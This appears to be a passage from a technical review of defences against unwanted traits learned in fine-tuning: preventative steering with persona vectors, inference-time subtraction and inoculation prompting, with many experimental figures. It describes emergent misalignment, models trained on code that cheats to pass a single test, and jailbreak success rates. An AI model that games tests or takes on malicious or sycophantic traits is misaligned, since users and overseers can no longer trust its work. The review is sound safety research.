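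The method is more selective on some models than on others. On Qwen3-4B, steering at a coefficient of 2 cut malice from 91.1 to 42.0, and the model still wrote 98% of its letters in capitals. On Llama, a coefficient of 6 cut malice from 93.4 to 49.1, with 97% of letters still in capitals. Both are better trade-offs than any in the table above at a similar malice score. The trade-off was slightly worse on Qwen2.5-14B, where malice fell from 94.1 to 67.6 and 93% of letters were in capitals.

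How much the method prevents also depends on the trait. Grant and colleagues ran a version of the test with capitals as the unwanted trait and Spanish as the harmless one. They trained the model on Spanish answers in upper case while steering with the capitals vector. At a coefficient of 1, the trained model scored 0.3 for capitals and 95.1 for Spanish, an almost perfect separation of the two traits. The result for sycophancy was more like the one for malice. At a coefficient of 2, sycophancy fell from 98.0 to 38.9, and the share of capitals fell from 99% to 36%.

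The malice vector interferes with learning to write in capital letters, possibly in part because malice and capitals always occur together in these data. A developer's real training set would more likely contain a useful skill throughout and a bad trait in only some examples, and the method might then separate them better. The capitals test also covers only one easily learned habit, so it gives a rough idea of how much useful learning the method prevents but cannot predict the loss on, say, a medical question-answering task.

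### Narrow harmful data and emergent misalignment

The training data discussed so far openly show the unwanted trait. Emergent misalignment is a subtler problem because it comes from narrow bad data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preventative steering stops it, with companies that sell fine-tuning as a service in mind. These companies cannot closely inspect every customer's data, and they want to prevent broad harm without hurting performance on the customer's task.

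They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets, one of code with hidden vulnerabilities and three of subtly harmful advice on legal, medical and security questions. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples. They added the malice vector at a coefficient of 5, the highest they tried, and steered the 7B model at layer 20.

The test for broad misalignment used the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer, and those scoring below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. The test for the narrow behaviour applied the same rule to questions from the training domain, such as new requests for medical advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

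| Model and data | Broad, undefended | Broad, with the vector | Narrow, undefended | Narrow, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| 7B, legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| 7B, medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| 32B, code | 4.2 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| 32B, legal | 40.8 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| 32B, medical | 35.4 | 0.4 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
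| 32B, security | 40.8 | 1.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

Preventative steering almost eliminated broad misalignment, cutting its rate on the smaller model by an average of 96.6% across the four kinds of data. It also made the models more coherent. On the smaller model, 11% to 23% of answers to the general questions were incoherent after undefended training, compared with 2% to 6% after training with the vector. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that these eight questions overstate how common emergent misalignment is, an objection that applies equally to the undefended and steered models.

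The vector also blocked much of the narrow behaviour, especially in the larger model, which learned almost none of the harmful legal, medical or security advice. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because they want a defence that still lets the model learn the customer's task. Few developers would mind a model failing to learn dangerous medical advice, but the vector might also block a task that looks suspicious and has a good purpose, such as producing flawed answers for a teaching exercise.

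Code is the exception, because the steered models still wrote insecure code nearly as often as the undefended ones, even though their broad misalignment disappeared. One possible reason is that code with a hidden flaw does not look malicious, so the malice vector supplies little of what the model has to learn to write it. Harmful advice is closer to the trait the vector represents, so the vector may stop the model from learning to give such advice as well as from becoming broadly misaligned. This is a guess based on four datasets, and each score comes from a single run.

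A coefficient of 5 may also be needlessly strong for some data. When Kaczér and colleagues tested different coefficients on the smaller model, a coefficient of 1.5 on the medical data cut broad misalignment from 19.8% to 1.5% and kept the narrow behaviour at 49.5%, close to the undefended 51.7%. The trade-off was worse on the legal data, where even a coefficient of 1 cut the narrow behaviour from 22.7% to 13.7% while leaving broad misalignment at 9.5%. On the code data, low coefficients made answers to general questions less coherent. At a coefficient of 1, 55% of these answers were incoherent, compared with 19% after undefended training. This is one reason the researchers chose 5.

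Kaczér and colleagues compared steering with several other defences, including their own, Interleaving++. It mixes in ordinary helpful conversations amounting to 5% of the training data, leaving out refusals and choosing conversations that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned one does. On the smaller model this cut broad misalignment by 94.3%, almost as much as steering, and fully preserved the narrow behaviour. On the larger model, 5% left broad misalignment at between 0.3% and 7.9%, and getting it below 0.5% in every case took ten times as much added data. They judge Interleaving++ the best method overall. Like Ustaomeroglu and Qu with BLOCK-EM, they were proposing a rival to preventative steering, but steering did well enough in their tests that there is little sign they put it at a disadvantage.

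### Harmless tasks, reinforcement learning and preference training

A company that added the malice vector to every customer's fine-tuning run would mostly be adding it to harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues found no cost in ordinary fine-tuning. One of their tasks was algebra in which the symbols change their meanings, so that, for example, a plus sign stands for multiplication and the reverse. The original model got none of these problems right. After undefended training it got 30.0%, and after training with the vector 34.9%. (A penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions, which is another common defence, left it at zero.)

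Steering improved accuracy on a second task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy averaged 40.7% over five runs without steering and 48.9% over five runs with the malice vector at a coefficient of 5, and it rose steadily with the coefficient. The cause is unknown. The researchers suggest that the vector may act as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, and they warn that the gain may be specific to their set-up.

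Preventative steering also doesn't seem to increase the traits when the training data is clean. The persona vectors team's *follow up experiments on preventative steering* tested the method on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which teaches a bad trait. Malice stayed at zero. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model shows to a small degree, dropped to about zero, and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

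Preventative steering worked much worse with reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems with GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than the others. Without any vector, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the malice vector at a coefficient of 1, accuracy did not improve, ending at 66.0%. At a coefficient of 5, it fell to 38.3%. These figures are averages over three random seeds. Results varied widely between seeds, but by far less than the gap between steered and normal training.

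The likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text. If the vector makes its solutions worse, few of them are correct and there is little good behaviour to reinforce. In ordinary fine-tuning the text already exists, so the vector cannot make it worse. The experiment used a small model, a single task and data with no bad trait to prevent, so it does not show whether steering could stop a model from learning to cheat for reward, for example. It does suggest that developers cannot simply reuse the fine-tuning recipe in reinforcement learning.

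Preference training resembles ordinary fine-tuning in that the model learns from finished answers. It sees them in pairs, one marked as better, and learns to favour the better one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts. Adding a planted trait's vector during training substantially reduced how often the finished model showed that trait, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. So the method can work outside plain fine-tuning, at least where the training text is fixed in advance.

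### Why hallucination is the hard case

Steering at one layer does little to prevent hallucination when the training answers are full of invented facts. In Grant and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a coefficient of 9 almost eliminated malice and sycophancy but left the hallucination score at 86.0. On Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 3 lowered the score from 99.2 to 98.5, about the same result as a random vector of the same length, which gave 99.4. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of 3 left the score at 77.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, 94.6 on Llama and 70.0 on Qwen2.5-14B. Coefficients up to 1.25 left it above 96 on all three models, although the same runs greatly changed how readily the models refused harmful requests.

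The failure looks worse in the test where the invented answers were in capitals. A coefficient of 9 reduced hallucination only from 99.8 to 96.0, but it reduced the share of capitals from 99% to 65%. The vector was strong enough to disrupt learning, but it mostly disrupted the harmless use of capitals.

The judge probably does not explain the hallucination result, since a second judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed on the direction of all 133 significant differences in hallucination that Grant and colleagues checked. Anthropic's team found that adding the hallucination vector to the original Qwen or Llama model made it invent information, so the vector does represent the trait in some sense. The original model's slight tendency to hallucinate does not explain the result either, because the model began with far more optimism than hallucination, and the optimism vector easily pushed optimism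 below its starting level.

The one clear success is the new-facts experiment in *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, where steering at every layer with a coefficient of 1.25 kept hallucination at its original level. That set-up differs from the failed ones in several ways, any of which could explain the better result.

The most obvious difference is the number of layers steered. When the vector is added only at layer 20, the last eight layers of Qwen2.5-7B can still learn to invent facts by other means. Steering at every layer leaves less room for this. It may also be stronger than a coefficient of 1.25 suggests, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer. The choice of layer may also matter when only one layer is steered. Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16 with a coefficient of 3 and got a lower hallucination score than Grant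 and colleagues did at layer 20 with a coefficient of 9, although the two groups' training runs may differ in other respects.

The training data also differ. In the one-layer experiments the training answers are fabrications, so a model that fits them well has to fabricate. In the new-facts experiment every answer states a true fact from after the model's training cutoff. *Persona Vectors* argues that a model can't tell a new fact from an invented one if it knows neither, so training on new facts makes it readier to state things it is unsure of. But the model can also learn the facts one by one without picking up that habit, and the vector only has to make it favor this way of fitting the data. There may be no harmless way to fit fabricated answers.

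The two experiments may also involve different kinds of hallucination. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied errors that appear after training on new facts. They traced these errors mainly to interference, in which learning new facts damages the model's knowledge of related facts that overlap with them. A model with this problem gives wrong answers about things it used to know, which is different from being prone to make things up. Steering with a vector for making things up would not obviously repair the lost knowledge. If training on new facts caused both problems, the hallucination score, which comes from 20 open-ended questions, might return to normal while errors about older facts remained.

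Finally, the trait was probably much stronger in the hallucination case than in the other. Training on invented answers without steering raises the hallucination score to 99, close to the top of the scale. The strength of the trait can make a large difference, since a coefficient of 2 removed almost all the malice caused by the milder malicious data but left a third of it on the extreme set. Steering at a single layer might also be enough for weaker hallucination data.

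No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, but a fairly small one could. It would fine-tune the same model on invented answers and on new facts, using the same settings. For each dataset, one run would steer at a single layer and another at every layer. If steering at every layer also worked on the invented answers, the failures would come from where and how strongly the model was steered. If it failed on them, the data would be the limit, and a developer whose training set was full of fabrications would do better to remove them than to look for a better steering coefficient.

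## Comparison with subtracting the vector when the model is used

A developer can instead fine-tune the model normally, then subtract the trait vector from its activations whenever it writes an answer, which is called inference-time steering. Anthropic's team tried this before they tried steering during training. It reversed the unwanted traits but also made the models less capable.

### The same vector with the opposite sign

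At the chosen layer, inference-time steering replaces each activation with

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell - \epsilon v_\ell$$

Subtracting the vector when the model is used means changing the model's activations for every token it generates. The weights are fixed by then, so the model cannot adjust to the change. Preventative steering instead adds the vector, and only during fine-tuning.

In the one-number example of how preventative steering works, adding $s$ during training and subtracting $s$ after training without it both leave a trait level of $1 - s$. If the vector affected only the trait, the choice between the two methods would be a matter of convenience. Any difference in quality must come from the vector's effects on the rest of the model.

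There are some reasons to expect subtraction to do more damage, though the experiments below measure only the outcome and do not test these reasons separately. Subtraction shifts the activations by the same amount whether the model is writing a threat or adding two numbers. The later layers learned to work with the activations that earlier layers normally produce, and a large shift moves the activations outside that range. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, describe steering as disrupting the model's usual distribution of activations and cite earlier findings of harm to fluency and general ability. The vector may also carry differences in tone, length or confidence that are unrelated to character.

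Small errors can also build up, because each token the model writes depends on the ones before it. If the shift gave each token a 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a 200-token answer would stay on course only about 13% of the time. Preventative steering avoids this problem in ordinary fine-tuning, where the text already exists, but not in reinforcement learning.

Preventative steering can be expected to do little damage because the original weights, which LoRA leaves frozen, were trained without any vector. The weights' ability to adapt to the vector during fine-tuning is a weaker reason to think the method safer, because whatever they learn in order to offset the vector remains after it is removed, when there is nothing left to offset.

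### The new-facts experiment

The persona vectors team compared the two methods while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, which were too recent to be in Qwen's training data. Claude then rephrased each fact as 20 short question-and-answer conversations, giving 20,000 training examples. To test the model, the team asked about each fact in a wording not used in training, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the answer was right.

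Before training, the model answered about 6% of the questions correctly, because some later events can be guessed from earlier ones. After training without steering, it answered 93% correctly but also made things up more often. The team then tried both methods at every layer with a range of coefficients, looking for the coefficient that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

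Subtracting the vector at inference time needed a coefficient of 2.0, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering needed a coefficient of 1.25, and accuracy was 79%. Ordinary training had raised accuracy by 87 percentage points, of which preventative steering kept 73 and subtraction kept 31. Subtraction also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering left it almost unchanged at every coefficient the team tried.

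This is the best evidence that preventative steering is the gentler method, because it compares the two methods on the same training data and at the same final hallucination score. However, it comes from one small model and one trait, and hallucination may be an unusually bad trait for subtraction. The hallucination vector points towards asserting things without good grounds, so subtracting it will probably make a model hold back when its confidence is low, which may well be the case for facts it learned a few hundred training steps ago. A malice vector has much less to do with reciting facts, so subtracting it might do less damage.

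The two methods also lose accuracy for different reasons. Subtraction doesn't change the weights, so the model still contains the facts it fails to give, and its accuracy would return to 93% if the developer stopped subtracting the vector. With preventative steering, the 14-point loss comes from facts that the model either never learned or learned too weakly to recall without the vector, so only further training could restore the accuracy.

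### Effects on general ability

Anthropic's team found that subtraction could also lower MMLU scores after training on other data. Fine-tuning alone can reduce MMLU accuracy, and in one case preventative steering seems to have avoided that loss. In a discussion of the work, one of Anthropic's researchers reported a preliminary run that fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the malice vector at a coefficient of 3.0. The steered model scored 72.3% on MMLU, against 68.8% for the unsteered one and 72.4% for the model before fine-tuning.

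Other groups have measured the side effects of steering finished models more closely, though mostly without fine-tuning and with vectors for other behaviours. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Raj steered towards and away from each behaviour, and chose the coefficient with the largest effect that kept scores on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests from falling by more than three percentage points. Raj then tested other abilities at those settings.

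Settings that had passed on MMLU lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, by 10.2 points on average. Each test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose more when the vector was larger relative to the activations. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, while a maths solution takes many steps, so MMLU may miss damage that builds up over a long answer. This matters for both methods because MMLU is the main evidence that preventative steering is harmless.

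Subtraction does not always remove the trait either. Raj had a judge model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy rating from 2.29 to 1.35, but subtracting the hallucination vector raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. Adding the hallucination vector raised the rating by the same amount. The vector had worked on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested it only on those would have missed the failure.

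*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making Google's Gemma-2 models express a chosen concept, at several strengths where the method allowed it. It scored side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, following instructions and safety. Side effects generally grew as the concept became stronger. Any method that altered activations and expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects overall. Vectors built as a simple difference of averages, like trait vectors, were in the group with the worst trade-offs. The study added concepts rather than subtracting a trait, but both change the activations that later layers receive. At low strengths some methods slightly improved unrelated scores, so a weak vector isn't necessarily harmful.

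Some researchers have found smaller side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than five points, but the largest change in MMLU accuracy was 8.5 points on one model and 12.3 on another.

Larger models might tolerate steering better. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models with vectors for seven character traits while the models wrote short answers to exam questions, and a judge rated each answer from 0 to 1. Steering towards a trait changed the average rating by 0.172 on Qwen3-4B but by only 0.021 on Qwen3-32B. On the smaller model, steering towards the opposite of any of the seven traits lowered quality. But steering can still harm a large model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method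 of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method was meant to correct only tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, but many neutral tokens fell there too. Steering the same model towards compassion did little harm, so the effect depends on the vector as well as the model.

### Tang and colleagues' audit

In an audit published in November 2026, Tang and colleagues ran both methods on all three of their models, with the sycophancy and hallucination vectors and coefficients from 0 to 3. On a quick reading, the results might suggest that subtraction is the better method.

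Inference-time steering pushed trait scores below 6 out of 100 on every model. Coherence stayed above 89 except on Llama with the hallucination vector, where it fell to 40 at a coefficient of 3. Preventative steering kept coherence steady or improved it slightly, but it suppressed the traits only partly, leaving scores of 28 or more even at the highest coefficient.

However, Tang and colleagues tested the two methods on different models. They used preventative steering while fine-tuning models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, but they subtracted the vector from the original models, which had not been trained on those answers. Without steering, the original models had trait scores between 4 and 34, and the fine-tuned models had scores between 89 and 100. Subtraction therefore had to remove a mild tendency, while preventative steering had to stop models from learning a trait that appeared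 in nearly every training answer. Tang and colleagues chose this set-up because the vectors came from the original models' activations, and they acknowledge that it prevents them from comparing the methods at equal trait scores.

The audit shows that subtracting the vector at a single layer can suppress a mild trait and leave the text readable on most models. It doesn't show how much subtraction it would take to lower a fine-tuned model's score from 95, or how well the model would still work by then. It also doesn't test whether the persona vectors team was right that subtraction reduces ability, because Tang and colleagues measured MMLU only for preventative steering. Those scores were stable across both traits and all coefficients, at 69.6% to 70.3% on the smaller Qwen model and 74.7% to 76.2% on the larger one. On Llama they ranged from 58.0% to 62.9%, but most of that spread was between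 the two sets of training data, and the scores barely changed with the coefficient.

### Refusing harmful requests

Tang and colleagues mainly asked whether preventative steering changes a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. Steering with the hallucination vector protected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the two other models against HarmBench attacks, lowering the attack success rate by 39 to 85 percentage points. Much of this drop may be repair, because fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had badly weakened refusal. On Llama, attacks succeeded 61% of the time after that fine-tuning, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on sycophantic answers.

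The sycophancy vector had mixed effects on safety. On Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often, even though the vector had reduced sycophancy more there than on any other model, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59% and HarmBench did not change. A developer who checked only one of these tests could conclude that the vector was safe or harmful, depending on the test.

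Subtraction may be no safer in this respect, but the audit did not measure its effect on refusal. Li and Kasneci steered finished models with vectors for corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, then tried several kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks' average success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The likely reason is that such vectors overlap with the directions a model uses for refusal.

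Li and Kasneci reduced this side effect by editing the vector. They searched for one direction they could remove from it to restore refusal without losing the steering effect or causing extra refusals of harmless requests. With the edited vector, the success rate was 15.7% on the Qwen model, below the rate with no steering, and 2.3% on Llama. The same edit might help with vectors used during training, since these also seem to be entangled with refusal, but the edited vector could affect training in ways that their experiments don't cover.

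### When each method is preferable

Inference-time steering is more practical for someone who has a finished model and no training data. They need a trait vector and access to the model's activations, which anyone running an open model has. Kaczér and colleagues report that computing a vector takes under an hour on one GPU for the models they used. Preventative steering requires control of the fine-tuning run. It can also reduce a trait that a model already has, but that means training the model again.

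Subtraction also lets the developer choose a vector after testing the finished model. If the model flatters people, they can build a sycophancy vector then, whereas preventative steering requires them to choose the vector before training. Anthropic's team partly addresses this by measuring, before training, how much further the training answers lie along each trait vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. The difference predicted which datasets would induce which traits. In a large set of real conversations, it also picked out examples that a judge model had passed as harmless, such as requests for romantic roleplay. Training on these requests tended to make models more sycophantic. The check works only for traits that already have a vector.

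A developer can change the strength of subtraction from one request to the next or turn it off, so a mistake is easy to undo. The effect of preventative steering is built into the weights, so changing the coefficient means repeating the fine-tuning. That is a minor burden for a small model but would be a serious one for a large model fine-tuned on a lot of data.

Subtracting the vector when the model is used adds little computation. Even at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it takes about 100,000 additions per token, compared with several billion multiplications for the rest of the model. However, every system that runs the model has to include the subtraction. If a company publishes the weights, anyone who runs them without the extra code gets a model that shows the trait. A developer could avoid this by building the vector into the model as a constant term, but the loss of ability would remain.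 Preventative steering produces a normal model that needs no special software.

A developer who controls training and knows which trait to expect should probably try preventative steering first, particularly if the model has to learn new facts or skills from the same data. Subtraction makes more sense for a model that someone else trained, or as a temporary fix while a better version is in training. A developer could also use both, with a low coefficient during training and a weak subtraction afterwards to reduce whatever remains of the trait. A low coefficient interferes less with other learning, and a weak subtraction should do less harm than a strong one, but this is a guess from results on each method separately.

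### What a fair comparison would need

Kaczér and colleagues also compare their training-time method, which reduced broad misalignment by about 95%, with the roughly 85% reduction that OpenAI's researchers achieved by steering a finished model along sparse autoencoder features. But the two groups used different models, data and kinds of vector, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

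A fair test would fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same bad data and use the same trait vector for both. One copy would be trained without steering and then steered at inference time, and the other would be steered only during training. The new-facts experiment already has this design, and the obvious next step is to repeat it with malice and sycophancy on several models.

Researchers should compare the methods at equal trait scores, because a coefficient of 2 in training is not equivalent to a coefficient of 2 at use. Each method also needs its own search over layers. The persona vectors team steered at every layer and Tang and colleagues at one, which may partly explain why subtraction looked so harmful in one study and so mild in the other. The final scores should come from questions that were not used to choose the settings. When Raj allowed a loss of only one point on the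 multiple-choice tests, 24 settings passed on the questions he used to choose them, but only 9 kept both their effect and the models' abilities on new questions.

Besides MMLU, the tests should cover what the training data were supposed to teach, as the new-facts experiment did. They should also include a task with long answers, such as maths problems, and several tests of refusal. Preventative steering needs several training runs with different random seeds, since a single run can do well by chance. Subtraction does too, because the model it acts on also comes from a training run.

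## Comparison with asking for the trait in the training prompt

Preventative steering supplies a trait through the model's activations. A developer can instead supply it in words, by adding an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaving it out once training ends. Two teams tested this method, called inoculation prompting, in 2025 papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues used open models, most of them small.

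### How inoculation prompting works

One of Wichers and colleagues' training sets consists of Python problems with answers that cheat. A typical problem asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, with a test that checks that the result for 10 is 2. The training answer is a function that always returns 2. Training on such answers with ordinary prompts teaches a model to cheat. To inoculate the model, the researchers add "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompt, along with an instruction to fail on all other inputs, and leave the answer unchanged. Users' prompts don't contain these instructions, and on such prompts the inoculated model cheats much less than one trained without them.

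The model can still learn something useful from the bad answers. Wichers and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2-7B only on cheating solutions, and with two of their four inoculation prompts it wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The cheating answers probably taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

Tan and colleagues used shorter prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. They also tried "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three kinds of narrow data that cause emergent misalignment. One kind, answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, was harmless in itself. The prompt removed almost all of the broad misalignment in each case, but the models still learned the narrow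 behaviour.

Anthropic describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting. Both methods induce the trait during training, which reduces how much training changes the weights to produce it, and both stop inducing it afterwards. Prompts can also be checked in much the same way that vectors are tested by steering. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that bring out a behaviour most strongly in the original model tend to protect best against it, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tried. In the fifth, the base version of Qwen2-7B did not follow any of the prompts, yet they still protected it.

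The wording of the training prompt can matter a great deal. In a sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts telling the model to praise the user reduced its praise but mostly failed to reduce its agreement with wrong answers.

### Setting both methods to the same cost

A strong enough version of either method will block almost anything, so a fair comparison has to fix the strength of each. The coefficient sets the strength of steering. To vary the strength of prompting, Grant and colleagues change the size of the set of prompts from which each training example gets one at random. Larger sets protect less.

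They match the two methods with the capitals test. They find the smallest set of prompts that lets the model learn at least half as much capitalisation as it does in undefended training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this set has three prompts and leaves 54.8% of letters in capitals. They then choose a steering coefficient of 2, which comes closest to that figure.

At these settings the two methods limit malice about equally well. After training on the malicious data in normal case, Grant and colleagues measured malice scores of 31.6 with prompting, 33.3 with steering and 91.7 with neither. On the milder malicious data the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 34.3, in the same order.

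At weaker settings, steering seems slightly more selective than prompting on this model. The malice score is about 61 with either a steering coefficient of 1 or a set of five prompts, but the steered model writes 96.5% of its letters in capitals, compared with 82.2% for the prompted model.

The experiments applied the same rule to other traits and models. The trait scores and the results for capitals in the table come from the same training runs, which used answers in capitals.

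| Trait and model | Prompts in set | Coefficient | Trait, undefended | Trait, prompting | Trait, steering | Capitals, prompting | Capitals, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 2 | 93.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 50% | 58% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 98.0 | 28.7 | 38.9 | 30% | 36% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 9 | 99.8 | 61.5 | 96.0 | 40% | 65% |
| Malice, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2 | 91.1 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 75% | 98% |
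| Malice, Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 3 | 94.1 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 87% | 93% |
| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 6 | 93.4 | 2.5 | 49.1 | 83% | 97% |

Prompting protects Llama and Qwen3-4B far better than steering does. On malicious data in normal case, the scores are 0.9 with prompting and 55.8 with steering on Llama, and 2.2 and 42.2 on Qwen3-4B. Prompting also does better against hallucination (60.7 against 86.0) and sycophancy (17.8 against 37.1).

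The match is only approximate, because Grant and colleagues could choose only from the settings they had tried. Prompting blocked more of the capitals in every row, so it was somewhat stronger than the steering it was matched with. This difference in strength can't explain much of the gap on Llama, because even steering with a coefficient of 9 left far more malice than a single prompt did.

When writing in capitals was the unwanted trait and writing in Spanish the harmless one, steering separated the two almost perfectly, whereas prompting blocked both, regardless of the number of prompts.

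### One fixed prompt or a rotating set

Qwen2.5-7B's malice score after training was 1.7 with a single fixed malice prompt, 31.6 with three prompts in rotation, and 75.7 with ten.

Weaker prompts in the larger sets can't explain this. Grant and colleagues trained a separate model with each of four strongly worded sycophancy prompts, and sycophancy ended between 2.4 and 14.1, compared with 94.1 for undefended training. When they rotated the same four prompts within one run, it ended at 52.6.

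They also measured how training pushes on the model's activations at the start. A rotating set of prompts produces about the same push as its members do separately, so the difference must come from how the updates add up over hundreds of steps. With a fixed prompt, the model sees the same cue in every example and can learn to be sycophantic after that particular sentence. With several prompts, the simplest habit that fits all the examples may be to flatter people whatever the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It reports that rephrasing the inoculation prompt from one example to the next can restore good traits that a fixed prompt had suppressed, but often makes the prompt much worse at suppressing bad ones.

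A fixed prompt can also block the learning of traits it doesn't mention. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single malice prompt reduced the capitals to 2.4% of letters, about the level of ordinary prose. In a separate run, a single prompt about writing in capitals, which didn't mention malice, left the model with only 18% of the malice it would otherwise have learned. A single prompt therefore protects this model partly because the model learns little of anything from the data. A single prompt was more selective on Llama and Qwen3-4B, which still learned 83% and 75% of the capitals.

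### How the training recipe changes the result

Tan and colleagues' Spanish prompt blocked Spanish but let the model learn to write in capitals. When Grant and colleagues tried the same prompt with their own training recipe, it blocked both. To find the cause, they varied the recipe and the training answers. The prompt kept Spanish at or near zero in every version, but the share of the capitalization that remained varied widely.

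| Training answers | Recipe | Capitals kept, compared with undefended training |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into Spanish | Grant and colleagues' | 35% |
| Translated into Spanish | The same, with the loss on answers only | 92% |
| Translated into Spanish | Tan and colleagues' | 98% |
| Written in Spanish by the model itself | Grant and colleagues' | 3% |
| Written in Spanish by the model itself | Tan and colleagues' | 58% |

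The recipes differ mainly in which tokens count towards the loss. Grant and colleagues count every token, including the inoculation prompt, while Tan and colleagues count only the answers. Tan and colleagues also use a smaller LoRA rank, a learning rate ten times higher and a single pass through the data. Prompting is more selective when the loss covers only the answers, and less selective when the model wrote the training text itself. Grant and colleagues' main results probably understate how selective prompting can be, because they count every token and their malicious data came from the model's own answers.

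The comparison with steering also depends on which tokens the loss covers. When the loss covered only answers, training with a set of three malice prompts gave a malice score of 23.9 and kept 75.1% of letters in capitals, both better than when it covered other tokens too. Steering works about equally well either way. Many developers train on answers only, so prompting may have a modest advantage for them even on Qwen2.5-7B, where the two methods had tied.

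Prompting's advantage over steering shrinks with longer training. After one pass through the malicious data, three rotating prompts held malice to 1.2, while steering left it at 23.6. After three passes the two were almost equal, because malice keeps rising under prompting but levels off early under steering. If the trend continued beyond three passes, steering would eventually do better. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that prompting weakens with more training, on the cheating and toxic-comment data. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt, and suggest mixing in examples that keep it following instructions.

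The prompt's position also matters. Grant and colleagues put it at the start of the user's message. When they moved it to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, malice fell from 31.6 to 13.2. Wichers and colleagues preferred the user's message because, in early experiments, using the system prompt reduced the model's useful learning more.

### Traits the model already has

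Steering can reduce a trait that the model has already learned much more than prompting can. When Grant and colleagues retrained the model that already scored about 92 for malice, steering lowered the score to about 30. Using anywhere from one to ten prompts lowered it by at most 1.6 points compared with undefended training.

Prompting did a little better on a model with a milder problem. Six prompts, each used alone, lowered its malice score from 34.3 to 25.5 on average, while steering lowered it to 2.1. For pirate speech, steering lowered the score of an already trained model from 87.9 to 12.9, while prompting left it at 80.2. Neither method reduced hallucination.

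One explanation is that a prompt can only replace learning that would otherwise happen, and a model that already has the trait has little left to learn from the data. Steering at a coefficient of 2 also pushes against the trait, so its effect doesn't depend on how much the model has left to learn.

### Subtracting and combining traits

A separate fellowship project compared the two methods in four settings and found that steering usually matched or beat prompting. Its results are averages over three random seeds.

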